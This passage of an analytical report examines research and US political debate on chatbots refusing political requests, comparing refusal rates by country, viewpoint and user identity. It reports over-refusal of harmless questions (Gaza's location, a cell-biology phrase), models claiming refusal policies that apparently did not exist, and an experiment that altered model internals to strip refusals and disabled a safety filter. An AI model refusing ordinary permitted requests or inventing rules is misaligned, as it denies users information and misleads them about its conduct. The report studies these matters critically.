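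Models declined nearly all requests involving violence regardless of the country, as one would expect of a harm-based rule. But when refusal rates are above 90%, any differences between countries can only be small. Grok 4 Fast, which refused such requests less often, declined 89% of those about restrictive places and 61% of those about permissive ones.

For political criticism, the gap varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about restrictive places and 16% of those about permissive ones. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% and 1%, and Llama 4 Maverick 30% and 0%. GPT-5.2 refused about equally, at 24% and 23%, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Because Google's two models differed, a single company-wide rule is an unlikely explanation. The figures for individual models need some caution, because the Board's separate breakdown for Taiwan shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing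 a quarter of such requests, which contradicts its statement that the model refused none.

### How well the law explains the gap

The pattern resembles law-based refusal, but Taiwan and Turkey don't fit it well. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for criticism of Taiwanese targets, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Turkey is in the restrictive group because it enforces laws against criticising the authorities, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both wrote all five flyers against its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

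A model might instead have learned to associate certain places with political danger. That would help explain the Taiwan result, since Taiwan often appears in texts about Chinese threats. It would also fit the finding that models generally refused flyers more often than limericks, since a flyer is meant for use at a protest.

Some of the models' opinions support the same interpretation. The models gave opinions about both groups of places equally often, but were more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest when the government was restrictive. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 responses that said this about restrictive governments, compared with 12% of the 145 that said it about permissive ones. The Board treats such reasoning as a clue rather than a reliable explanation. The models were also less likely to say that users should support the restrictive governments,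 which is hard to explain as simple deference to them.

Like Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro cited a policy that it did not follow. It declined to write three of five flyers against Xi Jinping, in one case explaining that it did not produce content attacking "specific world leaders", but then wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump, King Charles III and the leaders of Chile, Japan and Taiwan. All of the ten models except Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash claimed at least once to have such a rule, but as far as the Board could tell, the rules did not exist.

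The study cannot identify causes, which is its most important limit. The Board says that biases in the training data, later stages of training and deliberate restrictions could be responsible, alone or in combination. Calvert, who urges free-speech advocates to take the findings seriously, also considers the cause unresolved, including whether companies are giving in to government requests. The study contains no evidence of such requests. The Board's phrase "censorship-by-proxy" therefore describes a possible effect on users, not proven state censorship.

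The design has other gaps. The Board used only English and a small number of prompts, and it tested the underlying models instead of the chatbots built on them. It did not compare refusals across the four kinds of target. That comparison could be informative because a lèse-majesté law protects a monarch and not the government in general. The Board also did not use a fictional country as a control or request a flyer supporting a leader.

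### Changing the side as well as the country

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made both of those comparisons. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Half of the requests supported the government and half opposed it. Within each group, half asked for help organising other people, as with a petition campaign, and the rest only expressed an opinion. Writing a prompt for each of 18 topics in every combination of these conditions produced 216 prompts.

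The four models from US companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) together refused 22.9% of the requests set in China, 0.3% of those set in the fictional place and none of those set in the foreign democracy. Four Chinese models had a larger gap, refusing 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of those set in the democracy. The Oversight Board's finding about China therefore holds under tighter control, and the gap also appears in models not built under Chinese law.

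The US models refused 15.0% of requests for help with organising but only 0.5% of those that only expressed an opinion. Whether an opinion supported or opposed the government made no measurable difference to the refusal rate. For organising, Liu and colleagues' regression implies refusal rates of about 8% when the activity supported the government and 22% when the activity opposed it. Almost all of these refusals concerned China, because the models hardly ever refused requests set elsewhere.

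That is a viewpoint difference, but its cause is uncertain. The requests are in the first person, so the user appears to be organising people in Beijing or Shanghai, where opposing the government is riskier than supporting it. Refusals meant to keep the user safe could therefore produce the same gap as refusals meant to protect the government. A simple aversion to criticism is a poor explanation because it would not lead a model to refuse a rally supporting the government.

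Liu and colleagues note that research has found a similar priority among Chinese censors, who suppress posts that might bring people together more than posts that only criticise. They offer three explanations for why Chinese models refuse even some requests that don't involve organising people: caution by developers who are unsure what regulators will punish, spillover from ordinary safety training, and the content of the training data. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. For the US models, spillover and training data seem more plausible than fear of Chinese regulators, but this is also a guess.

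*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another paired test, which kept a harmful request the same and changed the group it targeted instead of the country. Among religious groups, all the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Americans, Canadians and French people were consistently among the nationalities with the lowest refusal rates. If a request is harmful whoever the target is, a consistent harm rule should produce similar refusal rates for every group. A company could reply that some groups face more hatred and need more protection, but that would be a policy of unequal protection, which the company should state openly.

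*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports a test in which models received a short biography of the user followed by a political question. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of the time when the biography was coded as conservative, compared with 3.1% for the comparison group. Both groups asked the same questions, so the difference came from the user's biography rather than the position a question took. Such refusals fall outside the usual definition of a viewpoint-based refusal, but they are hard to defend as harm prevention unless conservatives are more likely to misuse the answers. The pattern may not be common, since only five of the models tested refused at least 1% of questions accompanied by a biography.

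Refusals may also be a small part of any unequal treatment. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports a test of how even-handedly models respond to political requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused at similar rates, 7% and 8%, but DeepSeek was even-handed 82% of the time and Gemini 91%. Grok 4.3 refused most often, at 10%, and was even-handed only 53% of the time. A 10% refusal rate is too low to explain most of Grok's shortfall, which must come from differences in the answers it gave.

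### Masking the political intent

Yadav and colleagues compared a political request with a milder version of itself rather than with another political request. Their dataset, Politically Sensitive Prompts (PSP), contains 3,600 prompts. Half come from tweets that Twitter removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, some at a government's request. The other half come from a public collection of questions considered sensitive in China, which a DeepSeek model adapted to six countries. The same model made the tweets more explicit. The prompts include requests for evidence that Erdoğan has lied to Western Muslims and for a plan for US protesters to regroup if the police arrest their leaders.

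The researchers sent the prompts to seven models and had GPT-4o sort the responses into complete refusals (CR), partial refusals (PR), answers with no refusal (NR) and failures, which are irrelevant or nonsensical replies. They calculated the refusal rate without the failures:

R_r = CR / (CR + PR + NR)

Next, GPT-4o extracted the topics of each prompt and put them into a fixed question: "Can you answer questions about …?" The refusal rate on these masked prompts is R_c, which the study calls the rate of censorship. A third measure, susceptibility, gives the proportion by which refusals fell:

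S = 1 − R_c / R_r

If a model refuses 40% of the original prompts and 10% of the masked ones, S = 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75, meaning that masking removed three-quarters of its refusals. S would be 0 if masking made no difference and 1 if it removed every refusal.

| Model | R_r, original prompts | R_c, masked prompts | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.97 |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 0.90 |
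| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 0.54 |

Every model refused the masked prompts less often than the originals, but it is unclear which refusals should count as censorship because the study uses two opposite definitions. The introduction counts refusals that stop after masking, on the reasoning that the model refused the original prompts because of their political content. The methods section counts refusals that persist after masking. In the worked example, three-quarters of the refusals would be censorship under the first definition and one-quarter under the second.

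The two definitions also reverse the ranking. Llama 3.3 70B is the worst of the seven models if a large fall indicates censorship, and the best if persistence does. Yadav and colleagues use persistence in discussing their results and name DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 as models that actively censor. They also treat any R_c above zero as some form of censorship, so Llama 3.3 would count as censoring even though it refuses fewer than one masked prompt in a hundred.

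Persistence is the more sensible choice, because it is hard to see what harm a model prevents by refusing even to say whether it can discuss a subject. But the masked prompt changes the task, since the original might ask for a plan or a one-sided case against a politician, while the masked version needs only a yes. A model could refuse the plan on safety grounds and still truthfully say that it can answer questions about protests. Its refusals would then fall even if politics had played no part in them. A fairer comparison would keep the task and change the subject, for example by asking for a plan to keep a music festival running if its organisers fall ill.

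Masking also leaves the political topic in the fixed question, so a model that avoids every mention of Tibet can refuse both versions. R_c measures, at most, avoidance of a subject. It can't show which side a model favours, because masking removes the prompt's position.

The result for Llama 3.1 is weaker still. GPT-4o classed 87% of Llama's responses to the masked prompts as failures. The formula excludes failures, so Llama's R_c of 26.7% is based on only about 13% of the responses. Complete refusals made up 3.45% of all its responses to masked prompts. If the denominator included failures, its S would be about 0.95, the second-highest of the seven instead of the second-lowest.

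Yadav and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the wording of the prompt unchanged. They altered the internal representations of two models so that a simple classifier could no longer tell political prompts from prompts about other taboo subjects. Llama 3.1's refusal rate on the original prompts fell from 63.1% to 14.9%, and OLMo's fell from 21.0% to 9.4%. This method avoids the change of task, and the results suggest that Llama 3.1 reacts strongly to political content. But the alteration may have damaged more than the models' handling of politics. When the researchers applied it to LlamaGuard 3, a safety filter, the filter stopped working completely.

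### Comparing political figures and conspiracy theories

Noels and colleagues used the same request for every political figure: "Tell me about [Person X]". The request gives little reason to expect harm, and the user takes no side. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals, which the study calls "hard censorship".

Several models refused most often when asked about people from their developer's country. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China, and GigaChat and YandexGPT when asked about people born in Russia. The two Russian models also had very high refusal rates in Russian. These results are consistent with developers adapting to domestic law or politics, but a home-country pattern alone cannot establish that a refusal is law-based, because a company may also be cautious about domestic politics for commercial reasons. Gemini with its default filters, for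 example, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, although no American law forbids describing American politicians.

Refusal rates also varied by language. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese, while Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek had their highest rates in Arabic, though it is not the home language of any of their developers. The judge model also mislabelled some responses as refusals, including Gemini's reply that there were two prominent people called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

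The study's measure of soft censorship, or omission, comes closer to measuring viewpoint suppression. Noels and colleagues recorded omitted praise and omitted accusations separately, using lists of international crimes, human rights and the UN's development goals. A model that left out the crimes of one government's allies but reported those of its opponents would favour one side without refusing anything. The published comparison can't show this because it groups people by birthplace, which puts rulers and the dissidents they imprisoned in the same category.

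Harm and viewpoint are especially hard to separate in conspiracy theories, because a company can regard a false claim as harmful while the claim's supporters regard it as their political opinion. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) tested seven chatbots in November 2024, counting Grok's joking "Fun Mode" as a separate chatbot. Posing as a casually curious user, they asked about nine theories, including claims that the CIA killed John F. Kennedy, that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton and that Donald Trump staged an attempt on his own life.

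Most outright avoidance came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave one of three stock replies to 36 questions. In one of these replies, the chatbot said it could not help while Google was still improving how it discussed elections and politics. This is a restriction on a subject. FitzGerald and colleagues reasonably infer that Google designed the chatbot to avoid political risk. The other chatbots usually described the theory, then corrected it with facts.

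Chatbots corrected claims about September 11, Obama's birthplace, chemtrails and Hurricane Milton most consistently, and were much less thorough in correcting claims that Trump had staged the attempt on his life or rigged the 2024 election. They expressed disapproval most often when a theory was about race or immigration, such as the claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. They presented several explanations of Kennedy's assassination as possible and sometimes recommended books by conspiracy theorists.

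The chatbots corrected a claim against Democrats more firmly than claims against Trump, which a critic could see as political bias. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that the Trump theories were too recent to have specific safeguards and that general limits on election questions affected the answers. Recency cannot fully explain the difference, because Hurricane Milton struck after the attempt on Trump's life, only a month before the test. Still, nine theories are too few to establish a partisan pattern, and they differ in their evidence as well as their politics. It is easier to disprove that people controlled a hurricane than to rule out every theory about a shooting.

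The study made one controlled comparison, between neutral questions and leading ones that assumed the theory was true. The chatbots corrected the theory in 78% of responses to leading questions and 73% to neutral ones. A user's apparent belief therefore made little difference to whether the chatbots corrected the theory, at least in a single exchange.

### Which reasons each design can detect

| Study | Harm-based refusal | Viewpoint-based refusal | Law-based refusal |
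|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Partly, through the requests involving violence | No, because it requested only criticism | Possible sign, but danger to users could look the same |
| Liu and colleagues | Not separately from law | Yes, by reversing the side | Not separately from danger to users |
| Abboud and colleagues | No | Partly, by reversing two countries' roles | No |
| Yadav and colleagues | No | No, only avoidance of a subject | No |
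| Noels and colleagues | No | Potentially, through one-sided omissions | Possible sign, through home-country patterns |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Not separately from viewpoint | Not separately from harm | No |

Viewpoint is the easiest of the three reasons to test, because a researcher can switch the side a request takes and leave the rest unchanged. A difference in the model's responses shows only that the side mattered. The model may have treated one side as more dangerous, so the researcher also has to check whether that side is in fact more dangerous.

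An experiment to detect law-based refusals would have to vary the details that a law depends on. It could compare requests about a Thai king with requests about a Thai prime minister, or test models trained before and after a country repealed its ban on insulting the president. It could also change the user's stated location, which the Board kept fixed in Australia. A model that refused a user in Bangkok but helped one in Brisbane would be applying Thai law roughly where that law is in force. If the model refused both, it would be extending Thai law to people the law does not govern, or refusing for a reason unrelated to law.

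Paired prompts usually change the country or the side. To test for harm avoidance, a researcher would instead keep both the same and change only the danger, for instance by asking for a flyer for an authorised march and then a flyer for a march the police have banned. The organising requests in the experiment by Liu and colleagues come closest to this test, but organising people is politically sensitive as well as risky.

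According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), political and safety refusals appear to have largely separate internal triggers in at least one model. If this is true of other models, researchers with access to a model's internals could identify which kind of trigger a particular refusal involved, but not why the developer trained the model that way.

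## How political groups use the words censorship and safety

Researchers who study refusals usually leave the cause open, but politicians and campaigners are quicker to name one. Many of them took their explanation from an older dispute about social media, in which conservatives accused officials and technology companies of working together to suppress lawful opinion.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

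One of the best-known early complaints about political bias in a chatbot came in February 2024, when users of Google's Gemini noticed that its image generator seemed reluctant to draw white people, even when asked for Nazi soldiers, Vikings or British kings. Many accused Google of advancing a political agenda. Google called the results a mistake and switched the generator off. It was still off more than five weeks later, when the news site Quartz published a chatbot test by its sister publication Gizmodo.

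The complaint was more about the images Gemini produced than about its refusals. Gemini would typically draw a Viking on request, but with an appearance that was historically unlikely and that the user had not asked for.

An accurate picture of a Viking injures nobody, so preventing harm poorly explains the altered pictures. In that respect, the episode is better evidence for the conservative complaint than most refusals are. But it doesn't show that Google wanted Vikings to look this way. A developer might tell an image model to vary the people it draws, so that a request for a doctor doesn't always produce a white man, but forget to exempt historical scenes. Critics could fairly question the social aim behind such an instruction even if the absurd results were accidental.

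Gizmodo reported that Google then restricted its other AI tools so heavily that they refused even slightly sensitive questions. Gizmodo put 20 controversial prompts to each of five chatbots, and Gemini declined ten, including questions about whether undocumented immigrants help America's GDP and whether Donald Trump is a fascist. Grok answered all 20, while ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI refused the same three, about popular pornography sites, hotwiring a car and extracting the drug DMT.

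In Gizmodo's test, Gemini also declined to say where Gaza is and suggested a Google search, while the other four chatbots gave detailed geographic answers. Google had been attacked for left-wing bias, but its chatbot avoided a subject on which the complaints come largely from the left. Gizmodo did not present its test as conclusive. The test is also old now, and The Future of Free Speech found that refusals of controversial requests fell between 2024 and 2025.

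### An argument carried over from social media

Critics had linked AI to censorship before the Gemini episode gave them a vivid example. In September 2023, the journalist Michael Shellenberger (2023) testified to a Senate committee about what he called a "Censorship Industrial Complex" of government agencies and contractors, and asked why parts of the government had promoted AI for online censorship. In a later report on CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, the Senate Commerce Committee accused officials of having focused their censorship on social media and of now "setting their sights" on AI.

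People who suspect the government of pressuring social media companies have a reasonable argument for extending that suspicion to AI chatbots, because Google, Meta and Microsoft run both kinds of product and the same officials may deal with them about both. If the White House pressed Facebook over posts, it makes sense to ask whether anyone pressed Meta over its chatbot.

The phrase "AI censorship" has two meanings, and much of the political argument switches between them. It can mean using AI to find and remove what people post, or it can mean a chatbot declining to write something. Shellenberger's complaint was about the first. A government grant for software that flags false posts may be objectionable, but it isn't evidence about why a chatbot won't write a protest flyer.

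Critics also reject the original account of social media. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, wrote in August 2026 that the story of a censorship-industrial complex was basically baseless. His view carries some weight because he has long opposed efforts to ban disinformation and has criticised politicians who pressed companies to remove speech. He writes that readers might have expected him to welcome the story, but that its details did not hold up.

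### The House report of December 2024

*Censorship's Next Frontier* is the main congressional statement of the censorship charge against AI policy. The House Judiciary Committee's Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, then under Republican control, issued it in December 2024. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee, has since cited it in support of a bill. Her office's press release, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, lists among the report's findings that the Biden administration was funding AI censorship tools and "coercing developers to suppress content".

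The claim about coercion depends on interpreting work against bias as censorship. Biden's executive order on AI called for regulations against algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by an automated system. The committee's Republicans allege that this pressured companies to censor, according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. Engadget sceptically described the order and the alleged censorship as "seemingly distant dots".

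To reduce bias in a chatbot's answers, someone has to decide which answers are biased, and on questions such as immigration or policing that decision is partly political. A company that expects regulation has a reason to adopt the regulator's view, even if nobody orders it to. But bias rules also cover a good deal that has nothing to do with opinion. For example, a rule against hiring software that marks down applicants for their race doesn't restrict anyone's political speech.

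The evidence about funding comes mainly from an earlier inquiry. Hageman recounts in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* that the subcommittee reported in February 2024 on National Science Foundation grants to university and nonprofit teams, some worth millions of dollars. The subcommittee called the resulting products tools for "restricting certain viewpoints or promoting others" and accused the foundation of trying to hide its role in funding them. If the accusation is accurate, the foundation deserves criticism for secrecy. But the tools were for moderating what people post online, so funding them does not connect the government to a chatbot's refusals.

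Coercion would be the more serious finding, and it needs more proof: an official's demand, a threat or inducement behind it, and a subsequent change in a model. The House Judiciary Committee had tried to make a similar case about social media. Its *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) alleged a monthslong White House campaign against Facebook, Google and Amazon, and said that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies by the end of 2021 in direct response. People can dispute that account, but it includes specific companies, a period and a result.

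Part of the case about AI concerned future risks. The December report draws on testimony that Greg Lukianoff, head of the free-speech group FIRE, gave the subcommittee ten months earlier. FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on 'chilling threat' to free speech* (2024) describes his subject as the risk that AI and its regulation pose to free speech and the creation of knowledge. Such a warning is a good reason to write a law carefully, but it does not prove that officials had already coerced a developer.

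### Sixteen letters and what came of them

On March 13, 2025, three months after the report, the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan of Ohio, wrote to 16 firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, to ask for evidence. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he wanted to learn "how and to what extent" the executive branch had coerced or colluded with AI companies. The request suggests that the committee still lacked the central documents, although a committee can also ask about the extent of something it has already established.

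Jordan asked for records from January 2020 to January 2025. According to Engadget, the request covered communications about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of a model's content, inputs or outputs. That would include a conversation with an official about blocking instructions for a nerve agent, so the letters did not separate restrictions meant to prevent harm from political ones, though the replies might have. The letters also went to Adobe and Nvidia, which do not run speech platforms.

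Engadget called the letters subpoenas, which are legally binding. The House Judiciary Committee's own list, *Letters*, records them as letters and marks other items as subpoenas, including one sent to Alphabet a week earlier about the Biden administration and censorship. The list runs to July 2026 and contains no later subpoena on pressure over AI.

The 16 letters have led to no known published findings. Companies may have answered privately or may have had little to hand over. Without the documents, the lack of findings neither confirms nor refutes the charge.

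Another of Jordan's inquiries, easily confused with this one, did produce a large body of material. The House Judiciary Committee reported in *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) that it had received thousands of documents under subpoenas about foreign censorship. The ten companies it wrote to about those subpoenas include OpenAI and xAI. But the committee's report based on subpoenaed documents, announced in *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), is about the European Commission's pressure on social media platforms. It does not supply the evidence missing from the case about the Biden administration and AI.

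Some critics regard Jordan's own inquiries as pressure. Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025) mocked him for welcoming a concession from Google in a letter that condemned companies for conceding to governments.

He will lose his subpoena power on January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers have announced, under headings that include Nvidia, government surveillance and the White House's ties to industry. A Democratic majority has little reason to pursue the 2025 letters.

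### Tasks, opinions and accounts

Complaints about AI censorship often treat three kinds of restriction as one:

- **Refusing a task** leaves the user without a particular piece of work, such as a flyer or a slogan.
- **Withholding an opinion** leaves the user without the model's endorsement, although the model may still explain the subject or write for either side.
- **Denying an account** cuts a person or group off from every use of the product, including uses unrelated to politics.

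Ruiz (2026), in *Leftist AI Models Refuse to Endorse Free Speech Week for Americans*, reports that the Media Research Center tested the opinions of five chatbots by asking whether Americans should celebrate Free Speech Week. ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI said yes. Claude and Gemini did not answer yes or no. Claude wrote that the week's value lay entirely in "what you put inside it", and Gemini replied that the answer depended on how different groups saw the state of free expression.

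Ruiz can fairly call the answers evasive. Supporting free speech is not partisan in the way that supporting a tax cut is, and a chatbot that can't recommend celebrating it seems timid. But the chatbots did discuss the week, and nobody asked them to write a speech or make a poster in its honour. If either had refused such a request, the claim of censorship would be much stronger.

The test also had no comparison question, such as whether Americans should celebrate Earth Day or Labor Day, so it can't distinguish unequal treatment from a general reluctance to recommend things.

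The center had complained about the opposite behavior a year earlier. In July 2025 its researchers asked seven chatbots to evaluate political leaders in one word. The center's free-speech project, MRC Free Speech America, accuses Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok of answering with a strong bias against Trump on its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Claude, Copilot and Gemini mostly chose words like "complex" and "subjective". NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* described this as an apparent attempt to avoid any perception of bias.

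The center could reconcile its two complaints by saying that it wants equal treatment of politicians and a plain endorsement of free speech. It did object in 2025 that foreign dictators had been described in more neutral terms than Trump. But this is hard for a developer to turn into a rule, because a model that gives opinions will sometimes give one that critics object to, and a model that withholds them will be criticized for refusing.

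In *Claude shows the future*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Kendal (2026) warns that companies could deny AI tools to lawful groups with unpopular views. He says Claude declined to help brainstorm branding for the website of a Heartland Institute climate conference. Heartland, a free-market organisation, has held such conferences since 2008. It is best known for promoting doubt about climate science, according to PBS's *In Shift, Key Climate Denialist Group Heartland Institute Pivots to Policy*.

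This is a better example of possible viewpoint suppression than the Free Speech Week test. The organisation is lawful, and a conference logo or slogan seems unlikely to harm anyone. Anthropic might answer that promotional copy would spread false claims about the climate, but this concern about accuracy applies weakly to branding, much of which makes no factual claim.

The case lacks a paired prompt, such as the same request on behalf of an environmental group's conference, with each prompt tried several times. Without that comparison, the refusal might be due to chance.

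The column's subtitle, about denying tools to groups, overstates what happened. The user had access to Claude, which turned down one job. Kendal's worry about access still makes sense, because an account would be of little use to Heartland if the model refused all of the institute's work. Showing that Claude does this would take a record of many requests.

### The political uses of the censorship charge

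Conservatives direct the charge of censorship at federal officials and at AI companies. Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act would give Americans a means of redress if federal employees pressured AI companies to suppress speech. The Media Research Center uses a standing appeal on its site to ask readers to demand that technology firms "mirror the First Amendment". MRC Free Speech America (2025) attached this appeal to another chatbot test.

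The demand to mirror the First Amendment is clearer for a social network than for a chatbot. A network could do so by leaving up every lawful post. But the amendment has never required anyone to write a speech for somebody else, so it is unclear how it would apply to a machine that composes text. Taken literally, the demand might require a chatbot to write racist essays and left-wing attacks on Trump whenever users asked for them.

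The conservative case is strongest on hidden and unequal treatment. A few companies decide how widely used models answer, and users can't inspect the training. Gemini's image errors went in one direction, and in one experiment Llama 4 Scout refused more often when a user's biography was coded as conservative. This matters even without a government order, because a model that helps one side more than the other could affect a great many conversations.

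Officials have also used the center's tests to press companies for different answers. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a claim of deceptive business practices after their chatbots allegedly placed Trump last in a ranking of recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* treats the threat as a complaint that the companies were not censoring enough. Bailey argued that the companies had promised neutral facts and delivered something misleading. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, so a company could satisfy him only by changing or withholding it. Hageman's bill focuses on federal employees, so it would not address a threat from a state official.

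People on both sides of the argument over who should regulate AI also make the charge of censorship. In November 2025, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted to keep the power to regulate AI and opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI laws. MRC Free Speech America (2025) quotes him as warning that the plan would stop states from protecting people against "online censorship of political speech".

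Opponents of AI regulation invoke free speech to limit the government's power over AI outputs. A column at Blaze Media attacks the GUARD Act, a federal chatbot bill, because it would require chatbots to give government-written disclaimers in every interaction. xAI has sued Colorado over its AI law, arguing that the law silences speech that conflicts with the state's viewpoint. xAI also has a commercial interest in avoiding the law's costs, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. The Cato Institute supports xAI's free speech argument and adds that if Colorado's law stands, conservative states could easily forbid a different set of outputs.

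Civil libertarians make the charge of censorship most consistently, since they direct it at governments of either party. FIRE argues that engineers should not have to change their models every time the political climate changes. It accepts that laws may address fraud, discrimination and election interference, but objects to broad liability that gives developers an incentive to suppress lawful content. Such an incentive is plausible, because a company that can be sued for a bad answer but faces no penalty for refusing will tend to refuse.

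The Cato Institute argues that voluntary official safety standards could also push developers to narrow the range of lawful speech they consider safe, once the standards are combined with government purchasing, disclosure duties and audits. It proposes limiting such standards to listed catastrophic harms. Unlike DeSantis, it thinks replacing state laws with a single light federal law could benefit speech.

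In another analysis, the Cato Institute argues that export controls can restrict speech and access to information more than pressure over particular subjects can. It cites a dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The comparison makes sense because a person who loses access to a model loses all of its answers.

Critics of foreign governments object to those governments' influence on speech elsewhere. The Oversight Board found a reluctance to criticise repressive governments and warned of free-speech infringements "by proxy". Jordan's committee makes a related argument against European regulation, saying that rules made in Brussels change what Americans may post. The Board's concern, unlike the committee's, does not depend on European law.

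### Progressive complaints

The left uses the word "censorship" less often for AI, but it makes similar complaints. It has objected to Gemini's non-answer about Gaza and to Copilot's refusal to summarise an article about Israel's use of AI in the war there. Dai and colleagues found OpenAI's models refusing more Wikipedia pages about abortion in September 2025. Conservatives have objected to chatbots on the same subject for the opposite reason. In January 2025, the Media Research Center accused Meta AI of promoting abortion.

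Progressives can make a strong case when a model withholds ordinary information. Refusing to answer "Where is Gaza" protects no one from injury. But Gemini also declined to say whether Trump is a fascist, so avoidance of political trouble explains its behavior better than hostility to Palestinians does, though the effect on a user who wanted to know about Gaza was the same.

Another complaint from the left is that the government punishes AI companies for limiting how their products are used. Krugman, in *The Plot Against Intelligence, Human and Artificial*, argues that the Trump administration banned Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company wanted assurances that its products would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. He notes that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had accused the company of supporting "woke AI". 404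 Media reports that Sacks also accused it of trying to impose such AI through regulatory capture, the use of regulation for a company's own advantage. Calling Anthropic's limits "woke" turns a dispute about using Claude for weapons and surveillance into one about a chatbot's opinions.

### What the safety label covers

The case for safety restrictions is clearest when there is an identifiable victim and the user's politics are irrelevant. Child-safety advocates can usually point to such a victim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. A rule that stops a chatbot from encouraging a child to harm himself does not suppress any political view. Even a Gizmodo article critical of AI censorship called child safety an obvious reason for moderation.

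The child-safety label has political value because few people want to argue against protecting children. In one defence of state regulation, DeSantis cited both political censorship and predatory applications that target children. A child-safety bill can still reach much further than its purpose requires. One objection to the GUARD Act in the Blaze column is that the Act's disclaimers would appear in every conversation.

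Companies use the label "safety" for restrictions that concern harm but also affect harmless requests. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged a question about the "powerhouse of the cell", a schoolbook phrase for mitochondria. When the blogger Ben Thompson asked it about a study linking weight-loss drugs to a lower risk of breast cancer, the system moved him to an older model, Opus 4.8. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported both incidents, which Sacks had publicised. Anthropic acknowledged in an on-screen notice that its cybersecurity and biology safeguards might flag "safe, normal content as well".

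Neither question took a political side, so viewpoint suppression is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's filter against biological misuse could not distinguish a dangerous question from a school lesson. This is over-refusal, or something close to it given that the user could still get an answer from the older model. A free-speech campaign can legitimately complain about lost access to information, but the incidents do not support a claim of political bias.

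Anthropic placed other restrictions on Fable 5 for reasons beyond preventing injury. After a backlash over requests it had silently downgraded, the company changed its policy but said it would still downgrade some requests. Fortune (2026) reports that one reason was that the company's terms ban using its models to create competing AI systems, which Anthropic called a standard ban in the industry. Anthropic also cited national security, saying it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. It said the restrictions didn't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

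National security may be a sound reason to refuse help with a rival country's chips. Protecting a company from competitors is a business reason, and users could judge it more easily if Anthropic kept it separate from its safety reasons.

Governments change how they use the words "censorship" and "safety" as their interests change. In September 2026, Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", and later that month he signed an accord on frontier model safety with leading AI executives. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Less than a year earlier, Florida's governor had defended the state's right to regulate AI partly as a protection against censorship. China's government describes rules that cover political speech in terms of safety.

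Use of the safety label is hardest to detect when it is a cover for avoiding controversy. MRC Free Speech America's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that the Media Research Center found in January 2025 that Gemini refused basic questions about Trump's inauguration, which ChatGPT and Grok answered. Stating the date of an inauguration or the location of Gaza endangers nobody. Gemini was already declining political questions with stock replies in late 2024. Conservatives saw such refusals as bias against Trump, and critics of Israel saw them as suppression of Palestinian subjects, but Google's caution about its reputation would account for both.

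## US federal rules against refusals and ideological bias

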